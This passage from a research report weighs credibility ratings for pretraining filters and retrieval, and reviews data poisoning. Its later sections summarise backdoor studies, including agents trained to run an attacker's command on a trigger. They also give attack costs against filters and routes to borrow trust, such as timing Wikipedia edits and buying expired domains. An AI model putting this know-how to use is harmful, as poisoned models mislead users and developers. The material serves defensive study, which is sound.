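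|---|---|---|
| 92% | 99% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |

The style filter changes nothing, and GPT-3's filter behaved much like it on news. The credibility filter helps little where most of the text is already right, but a lot where errors are common. This suggests using crowd ratings on disputed subjects rather than on the whole corpus. Community Notes covers many such subjects. Obscure subjects are harder, because a few bad pages can outnumber the good ones and hardly anyone will have rated any of them.

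The formula also assumes that documents are either right or wrong about the question, but a misleading document can get its facts right. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts inflated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models' output omitted the inflated number but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. In another experiment, the posts' misleading wording produced the same claim even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. A filter that checked only the figures would have let those posts through.

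Tian and Rizoiu also found that direct questions do not fully reveal how false text has affected a model. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, then had them play a card game that depended on knowing the capitals. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. But for some facts that the models still answered correctly, their choices in the game also shifted towards the false answer. A developer who tested a crowd filter only with direct questions could therefore miss both harm and improvement.

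### Labelling text instead of removing it

A label would let the model learn from a doubtful page while learning that the page is doubtful. Every page already has one simple label, its web address. Gao and colleagues put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model had to predict only the document, not the label.

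The model trained with labels averaged 56.7 over the ten tests after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7 after the same amount and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Replacing the source names with meaningless codes showed that labels help mainly by identifying which pages come from the same source. The model can then learn what each source is like without a rating.

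Users can also put a website's name in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 60.9 with the name of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented names such as factquizmaster.com also improved scores, so the model was responding partly to what a name suggests. A propaganda site can choose a respectable name, which would be easier than faking a crowd rating.

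Quality labels have been less successful. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, using different labels. The table gives the models' average scores on nine tests, with and without five worked examples before each question.

| Label during training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
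| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Training with web addresses helped only when the question came with examples, and adding a quality score removed the benefit. With five examples, the model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for their own method, possibly because the two studies used different text and tests.

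*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation for the role of examples. In its experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt. A longer prompt gave them enough information.

These results make it less likely that a crowd rating would help, but they don't rule it out. FineWeb-Edu had already removed pages with low quality scores, so there was little difference left for the labels to mark. The scores also measured educational value, and a classifier had computed them from text that was already available to the model. A crowd rating could add information that is not on the page, such as a website's history of invented stories.

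### Can a model learn whom to trust?

Reliability labels work only if a model learns to treat claims with one label as more reliable than claims with another. Two sets of experiments suggest that models can learn this, at least on a small scale.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people nonsense names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They trained a model on definitions of these names and on questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. Both tags were random letters, so the model could learn which one was reliable only from whether its definitions matched the answers.

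The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, this time without questions or answers. The model learned more of the definitions that had the reliable tag. The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and was stronger in larger ones. In one test, for unexplained reasons, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable one.

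Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used labels that look more like real sources. They invented two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, and trained GPT-3 on the outlets' contradictory descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, other text in the training set agreed with one of the outlets. They then asked the model about the other 20.

| How often other text agreed with TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews |
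|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet to prefer. But when TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it 92% of the time, so it rarely followed the other outlet, which was right the rest of the time. Real sources rarely contradict each other as neatly as these two, and the model only had to repeat a description. When the researchers tried to make it act on the more reliable description, early results were inconclusive.

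Labels may also fail to stop a model from learning falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents about invented facts, with a notice on each document saying that it was false. The models could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them could still make the models believe the invented facts. The notices weakened that belief noticeably only for the most outlandish facts. They did least for plausible falsehoods, where a credibility label would be most useful.

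All three studies further trained existing models instead of labelling a whole pretraining corpus, where a model would see each source far more often. For now, the evidence favours removing pages known to be false and labelling only websites whose record is mixed.

### The experiment that is missing

Two arXiv searches for research on bridging turned up no model trained on text selected by bridging scores. The searches did not cover text selected by staked votes or market prices.

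*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes the closest idea, which is to use the note intercept as a reward when training a model to write notes. This training would come after pretraining, so it would not change which web pages the model had learned from. It could also teach the model to sound agreeable instead of being accurate.

A direct test would train four otherwise identical models on text from the same crawl. The first would use all the text, the second would leave out websites that a crowd rates poorly, and the third would keep those sites with their ratings attached. The fourth would leave out the same amount of text on the same subjects, but from randomly chosen sites. This fourth model is needed to tell whether a change came from the ratings or just from having less text.

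The researchers would also need test questions about claims that the low-rated sites get wrong. Those sites might supply less than 1% of the corpus, so removing them would hardly affect an average score on tests of school science or common sense.

All of Mohri and colleagues' experiments together took a little over 20,000 hours on a single high-end AI chip, or about $60,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, so cost is not the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that models as small as theirs retain few facts, so they might fail questions about disputed claims whatever text they were trained on. Researchers could instead continue training a larger open model on each version of the text, but that model would already have learned from many of the pages the crowd wanted to exclude.

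## How should a retrieval system use credibility ratings?

Unlike a model that has finished pretraining, a retrieval system can use a changed rating within a day. Because it selects sources after receiving the user's question, it can require higher ratings for medical questions than for film reviews. It can also show each source's rating beside the answer.

Retrieval leaves less room for error than pretraining, though. The model may read only five pages, so one false page can determine the answer, whereas in pretraining the other pages on the subject can offset it.

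*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured how much damage one page can do. It used GPT-5 to write four miniature webs, with 15,476 articles about invented subjects, so that models could not answer from memory. The models could search and read with almost no limit. In one condition, a detailed but false article appeared at the top of the first search results.

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
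|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The models searched only slightly more when the false article was present, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. The human figures come from a small sample in one of the four webs, so they mainly show that the questions were answerable. The search results gave each site's domain but no credibility rating, so the experiment shows the danger of false articles but doesn't test whether ratings would reduce it.

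Newer models vary widely in how often they repeat recommendations from planted pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted pages promoting particular products or services in the search results of 13 models. The share of cases in which a model recommended what the pages promoted ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test questions were about real subjects, such as health and finance, where a model can also draw on what it already knows.

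### Three ways to apply a rating

The simplest design is to exclude low-rated sites from the index. Their pages never reach the model, so they can't mislead it, however persuasive they are. But exclusion can also remove the only page with the answer.

A second design keeps every page and multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

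| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government health page | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Blog post | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The blog post is the closer match, but the government page ranks higher. With these weights, a government page outranks a blog post whenever its similarity is more than 56% of the blog post's (0.50 / 0.90).

The same rule can exclude the only page that answers a question. If the next question is whether a rarely used drug causes vivid dreams, for example, the only page that mentions this may be a nurse's forum post.

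| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government page on the drug's approval | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Journal article on related drugs | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| News report on the drug's price | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Charity's leaflet on the disease | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Government page on reporting side effects | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Nurse's forum post, with the answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

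The nurse's post would rank first by similarity alone. Weighting by credibility ratings moves it to sixth, so a system that passes only five pages to the model drops it. The model then receives five higher-rated pages, none of which answers the question.

A developer could reduce this risk by discarding poor matches before applying the weights. A minimum similarity of 0.60 would leave only the news report and the nurse's post. The developer could instead soften the weights by taking their square roots. The nurse's post would then return to first place with a score of 0.57, and the government page would still rank above the blog post on the painkiller question, by 0.66 to 0.59. The system could also reserve one of the five places for the closest match, whatever its source.

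The third design passes the rating to the model along with the page and leaves the model to decide how far to trust it. The system can write the rating into the prompt, or it can act on the model's internal workings. *CrAM* (2024) takes the second approach, reducing the attention that parts of the model give to low-rated documents. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each piece of the input affects the output.)

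*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a variant in which the model answers the question separately from each source and the system takes a weighted vote. If one source with a weight of 0.9 supports one answer and two sources with weights of 0.4 each support another, the first answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The effect of the ratings is easy to inspect, but the model has to write an answer for every source, which is slow when there are many.

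### How well does weighting work?

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights raised precision in the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72 in a test of only ten questions, meaning that 36 of the 50 results were relevant instead of 24. The researchers ran no significance test. They counted a page as relevant if it was on the right topic, regardless of its source, so the gain doesn't show that the retrieved pages were more accurate. Precision may have risen only because pages on the right topic tended to come from highly weighted sources in this collection of 120 documents.

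The weights helped much less against the ten documents in the collection that contained false medical claims. These documents took 16 of the 50 places before weighting and 14 after. The results improved for four questions, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. All the false documents had labels with low weights, which made the test easier than it would be on the open web, where someone can disguise a hostile page as a better kind of source.

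Softer weights would have lost most of the gain in precision. On four of the questions, the original weights raised the number of relevant pages from 10 out of 20 to 16, while a set with a much narrower range raised it only to 11. A developer has to balance that loss against the risk of burying the nurse's post, and four questions are too few to determine the right balance.

Better evidence on lost answers comes from *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. Its researchers divided Wikipedia documents among six sources and corrupted each source to a different degree. The system learned each source's reliability from whether the answers it contributed to were correct, and ranked documents by

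score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

where α sets how much reliability counts. Because this formula adds the two terms, a reliable source's page keeps part of its score even if it has nothing to do with the question. Multiplying them would give such a page a score near zero.

When all six sources covered the same documents, the ratings raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.6% to 42.7%. When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, even though the researchers had lowered α from 0.5 to 0.2 for that case. The system promoted irrelevant documents because they came from reliable sources.

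Weighting sources by reliability probably suits some subjects better than others. Dozens of outlets report the same election result, so a system that avoids the worst of them will still find it. Far fewer sites describe a rare disease, so a system that prefers the most reliable of them may miss the one with the answer.

The researchers kept the scores on a blockchain so that nobody could secretly alter them. Each update cost between 1.1 and 2.6 cents. At two updates per question, a service answering a billion questions a day would pay more than $20 million a day. An ordinary database with a public log would be far cheaper, but users would have to trust whoever ran it.

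### Does the design matter more than the ratings?

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, compared several designs on questions that require facts from more than one document. They added one document of plausible falsehoods for each question. Some runs used ideal ratings, which identified the false document perfectly, and others used ratings from a language model. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from one of the three test sets. The model scored 49.9% without the false documents and 19.3% when they were added without ratings.

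| How the system used the ratings | Ideal ratings | Model-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded low-rated documents | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| Put the rating in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Reduced attention (CrAM) | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, version TBS | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, version SBS | 55.1% | 32.3% |

(The first figure for exclusion is the score without the false documents, since ideal ratings would remove exactly those.)

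Every design recovered much of the loss. But each did at least 9.9 percentage points worse with generated ratings than with ideal ones, which is more than the gap between the best and worst designs in either column. A developer with a limited budget should probably improve the ratings before trying a more elaborate way of using them.

ReliableRAG rates individual statements instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, received, the Nobel Prize in Physics). A language model gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10, and the system links relevant, credible statements into a chain that leads to the answer. Rating statements separately lets the system keep the true ones in a partly false document. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that selects statements by relevance and credibility,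 the TBS version's score fell from 53.4% to 37.8%.

The comparison between exclusion and labelling is less dependable than it appears in the table. With generated ratings, the two designs have identical scores to two decimal places for all three models on the other two test sets. Methods that worked differently would be unlikely to match so exactly. The generated ratings also depend on what the rating model already knows, so they would probably be worst for recent news, where retrieval is most useful.

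None of these experiments used ratings from a crowd. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon wrote their own ratings, the blockchain system learned its ratings from whether its answers were correct, and Jiang and colleagues used either perfect or generated ratings. Crowd ratings would help most where they are more accurate than the ratings a language model can produce by itself.

### Do models weigh sources without help?

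If models already discounted unreliable sources, developers would have less need for outside ratings. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in almost 670,000 trials. In each trial, they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either the true answer or a half, a third, double or triple the true answer. All 132 sites had expert scores from Lin and colleagues' set.

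The models changed their answers hardly any more for reliable or popular sites than for others. The size of the change had a correlation of about 0.03 with a site's expert score for reliability and about 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship.

The researchers then asked the models to rate each site before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores, so the models could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. Lin and colleagues found correlations as low as 0.32 between some pairs of expert rating sets. But the changes in the models' answers still had a correlation of only 0.089 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models' ratings were therefore only moderately accurate, and the models applied them inconsistently.

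The answers ranged from small percentages to large national statistics, and mixing them could hide a real effect in the overall correlation. Comparisons within the same question avoid this problem and gave a similar result. Without help, models made the larger change for the more reliable of two sites only 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a figure was plausible but no better at using the source. Describing the figure as a retrieved web snippet made little difference in the two models tested this way.

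A model that barely distinguishes between sites when their figures conflict with its own is a poor final safeguard against unreliable sources. The models' behaviour is partly defensible, though, because a good newspaper isn't an authority on how many pupils each teacher had in Angola in 1984, and a sensible reader might also give its name little weight.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used sources that differed far more. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a forum and fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. They instructed models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available.

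When the only relevant document was fan fiction or a similarly unreliable text, every model repeated its "facts" more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, especially the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All of them could say which sources were better when asked directly, but they failed to act on that knowledge, as in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment.

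The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the pattern suggests that a rating passed to the model is most likely to work when a better page is available for comparison. So if every retrieved page has a low rating, the system should search again or warn the user instead of relying on the model to refuse.

Labels may also fail when the model can take actions as well as answer questions. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models sometimes took simulated actions based on false notices that they explicitly distrusted, and that asking them to judge a notice's credibility changed what they did. For a system that can spend money or change records, excluding doubtful pages is safer than labelling them.

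### The pull of a famous news brand

Models can also give a source's name too much weight. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events, asking them to choose one of the left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles on each. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared above right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

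In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) found a similar effect in models that read screenshots. They put the names of eight news outlets above the same articles and asked whether each outlet was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The main model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.00.

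The researchers then varied the evidence in the articles. The outlet's name affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as whether the article cited named sources and public records. An article with weak evidence passed under the name of a respected outlet, and one with good evidence failed under the name of a poorly regarded one. But the question was about the source, so it was reasonable for the name to affect the verdict. When the question was whether the article cited specific sources, the verdict depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

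These results seem to contradict those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Models use reputation when they choose between articles or judge an outlet, and mostly ignore it when they revise a figure. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will give a source's reputation the right weight, or any weight. If the model also sees the outlet's name, adding an outside rating could make it count the same reputation twice. To prevent this, a developer could hide the name from the model while it weighs the evidence and show the name to the user with the finished answer.

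Instructing the model may sometimes help. Liao and Cao cut the effect of the outlet's brand by 89% with a sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet. Khan and colleagues had little success with a similar instruction, but they used different models and a different task, so developers would have to test the wording on their own systems.

### Most sources have no rating

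A rating can help only if the retrieved page has one. Wang, Vu and Singhal (2027), in *The Tag is the Signal*, collected 9.37 million messages from 234 public Telegram channels and looked up the linked websites in Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Telegram messages | Number | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,371,099 | 100% |
| With a web link | 1,788,007 | 19.1% |
| With a link to a rated site | 431,900 | 4.6% |

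Only 24.2% of the Telegram messages with links pointed to a rated site. A filter that required a rating would discard the other three-quarters, along with every message that had no link. Telegram is an unusually hard case, because many of its messages are screenshots, forwarded claims or links to obscure sites. Of the rated links, 62.8% led to sites with low credibility, so they weren't typical of reputable news either.

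AI search systems cite better-known sites, but many of their citations also go to sites without ratings. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. News sites received 9.0% of them, and 80.8% of the news citations went to sites with an expert score in Lin and colleagues' set, or about 7% of all citations. Most of the rest went to other kinds of site, such as social media and technology sites, for which news ratings are little use.

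The weight for an unrated site matters a lot when most sites are unrated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35, lower than blogs. An unknown site that matched the question perfectly would score 0.35 and rank below any government page with a similarity above 0.39. A fairer default would be the average weight of rated sites of the same kind, which the system could revise as ratings arrived. But a hostile operator could keep opening new sites to benefit from the default, so medical and financial questions may need a lower default.

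Some reliable pages are missing from the index. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that a quarter of reputable news sites bar more than ten AI crawlers. Some of those crawlers may only collect training text, which would leave the sites available for search. But if a site also bars the search crawler, the system can't promote its pages by weighting them more heavily, and raising the weights of the remaining sources won't replace them.

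### A source can be right about one subject and wrong about another

Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is more credible on medicines than on films. A single rating for the whole domain can't express this difference. They also note that nobody has large-scale data on how reliable sources are for individual claims. Wikipedia's editors sometimes grade a source by topic, as when they rate the *New York Post* separately on entertainment. A retrieval system is well placed to use such grades because it can match them to the subject of the question.

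Rating each of the 11,520 sites in Lin and colleagues' set on each of the 24 topics that Olmo 3's developers used would take 276,480 ratings. Most combinations of site and topic would never matter, so a crowd could start with the ones that come up most often in users' questions.

Models already judge some sources differently by subject. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models choosing papers for a seminar picked those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were health research, but 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which cover many subjects. A developer might therefore use a model to estimate subject ratings for specialised sources, and reserve human raters for general news sites.

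Even a subject rating can't show whether a particular claim is true. To check a claim, the system would need something like ReliableRAG's scores for individual statements, or a Community Note on the same claim. A developer could use the source's rating to choose which pages to retrieve and a claim-level check to decide which claims the answer may include.

### How do AI search products choose their sources?

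The companies' products give users little explanation of how sources are chosen. Yang cites a study in which 21 expert users complained about the lack of transparency in how AI search systems selected sources. Outsiders therefore have to infer the selection rules from the citations.

Yang's data came from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, on a site where users compared answers from two systems. OpenAI's models cited Reuters more than any other news source, Google's cited the *Times of India* group's site indiatimes.com most, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most. For all three companies, the citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets and leaned left, and they rarely went to news sites with low credibility.

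This doesn't show that any of the companies uses credibility ratings. Earlier audits found that ordinary search engines also favour a few popular outlets and seldom show low-credibility sites, so the pattern may come from the search engines the AI systems rely on. The products may also have changed since spring 2025.

Credible sources don't guarantee a correct answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited highly rated sites when they checked political claims, even when the researchers left out the fact-checking site PolitiFact. As its title indicates, the models still needed curated material to check claims reliably. A credibility filter can narrow the choice of pages, but the system must also find the relevant passage and interpret it correctly.

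Competition for users may not push companies towards better sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the quality of the cited outlets and which answer users preferred. Since the systems rarely cited poor outlets, Yang had few chances to see users reject one. But if users don't reward reliable sources, a system that learns source weights from their approval will not learn which sources are reliable. It would need feedback from people who had checked whether the answers were correct.

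## How much protection do these filters give against data poisoning?

Data poisoning means planting text so that a model that trains on it or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. Credibility filters make this harder for attackers who publish on new or disreputable websites. They do little to stop hostile text on websites that people already trust, and they give attackers more reason to get into those sites.

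### How little hostile text is enough?

About 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a simple attack, even on a fairly large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to teach it to write gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. A hidden behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a backdoor.

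The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, three of four attacks worked when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents.

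Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

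Teaching a model false beliefs is a different task, because the model has to give wrong answers to ordinary questions. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation. Their models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles, about one million tokens out of 100 billion, led to 4.8% more harmful content.

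Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the share of false text must stay the same as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' result might suggest that fewer articles would be enough. It may not apply here, though, because a false claim about vaccines has to compete with many true ones, while clean text rarely contradicts what a model learns about a meaningless trigger phrase.

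Later work has shown that more dangerous backdoors can survive post-training, though they seem to need far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. About 500,000 hostile documents made up 0.1% of the training text. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another.

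In a single training run with only 2,500 documents, the figure for the weaker trigger fell to 1.4%. The attack worked better on larger models. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would not notice the backdoor from those scores. None of these studies shows that 250 documents could make a model dangerous or change its answers about politics.

### How many more attempts does a filter require?

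Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile pages, and each page has an independent chance of getting through. To get 250 pages past it, an attacker needs about

attempts = pages needed / share that gets through = 250 / 0.01 = 25,000

With 25,000 attempts, the chance of reaching 250 is about 50%. Around 28,000 attempts would raise it above 95%. The table also includes the cost of writing the pages, at a quarter of a cent each, which is the highest cost per page that Alber and colleagues' estimate implies.

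| Hostile pages stopped | Attempts needed | Cost of writing them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | Less than $1 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $6 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $63 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $625 |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 | $6,250 |

Poisoned documents are so easy to write that even a very good filter adds little to the work of writing them. Publishing them where a crawler will collect them is harder. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, rather than by how many documents they needed.

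Ordinary data cleaning also offers some protection. Olmo 3's developers kept about 3.8% of their original documents. If hostile pages survived at the same rate, an attacker would need about 6,500 pages for 250 to remain. Carefully written pages would probably survive more often, because most of the cleaning removes junk and duplicates.

When a filter rates whole websites, all the pages on a site pass or fail together. If the filter rejects 99% of hostile sites and the attacker puts 250 pages on each one, the attacker needs only one site to get through. The chance that at least one does is 1% with one site, 63% with 100 sites and 95% with 300. At an assumed $10 per domain, 300 sites would cost $3,000, which is far more than writing the articles would cost but still affordable for many organisations.

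The 99% figure also assumes that each hostile site starts without a reputation. If an attacker controls one site that the filter already trusts, all 250 pages can get through at the first attempt. An account that can publish freely on a trusted site would work just as well.

If an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of a site or account that the filter trusts, the overall chance of success is at least 5%, even if the filter blocks every other hostile page. Making the filter stricter about unknown sites would not lower that minimum.

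A developer could limit how much new text the filter accepts from any one site. If each site could contribute only a fifth of what the attack needs, the attacker would need five trusted sites instead of one. The limit should apply to the amount of text, not the number of pages, because one page can be very long. But the limit would also exclude much of what a busy newspaper publishes.

### How do attackers borrow trust?

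Attackers don't always have to take over a trusted site. Sometimes they can use its reputation briefly or inherit it from a previous owner.

Wikipedia, for example, periodically publishes copies of its articles, which developers use for training. A malicious edit that is present when Wikipedia makes a copy can end up in a model's training data, even if an editor soon removes it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described this weakness. Souly and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large training corpus. That is almost three times the share that Hu and colleagues used, but it is an upper limit. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

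One proposed defence is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to just before an article is copied. Another is to hold back recent edits long enough for trusted moderators to correct them.

If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register it and inherit its incoming links and perhaps its credibility rating. This particularly affects datasets that are lists of web addresses, because the content at an address can change after the dataset's creators select it. Carlini and colleagues wrote a patch for the most popular download tool to let it check whether a file had changed.

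The patch fixes part of the problem for developers who use it. But a crawler visiting a page for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with, and checking a file doesn't update a site's rating. A filter should therefore reset a site's rating when its owner changes. Wikipedia's editors did something similar when they gave CNET separate grades for different periods.

Links from trusted pages can also help a hostile site. Common Crawl favours well-connected sites, so a single link on a respected page might make its crawler more likely to visit the site. Some quality classifiers are trained on pages that people have linked to, so the same link might make a classifier more likely to favour similar pages.

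### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish material from Russian news outlets and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the network began in 2014 and targets more than 80 countries and regions. In 2024, the French government agency Viginum traced it to an IT business in Crimea.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers infer from this behaviour that the network publishes mainly for crawlers and chatbots.

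Some of the network's pages have reached places where AI developers collect data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab suggests that the crawler had begun to give the site higher priority. Links may have contributed, since the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found hundreds of web pages that link to the network.

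A page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab's researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 to complete an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. They could not properly test Pravda's articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. They failed to reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived almost 10,000 of its pages.

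The network has also appeared in two of the crowd systems that a filter might use. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About 79% were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in English. Many of the pages were biographies or chronologies of the war, and the Ukrainian ones often documented Russian losses. A filter that counted Wikipedia citations as endorsements would have credited the network with all 1,907 links, even though a link doesn't mean that the article repeated propaganda.

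Counting citations in Community Notes would be even more misleading, because it would treat warnings about the network's sites as recommendations. DFRLab found 153 notes that cited the network, but most did so to debunk its claims or point out its connection to Russia.

The known sites are easy to block because DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst track the network on a public dashboard. But the operators can open new ones, and the original articles and Telegram posts would remain available elsewhere.

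### How often do chatbots repeat the propaganda?

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation.

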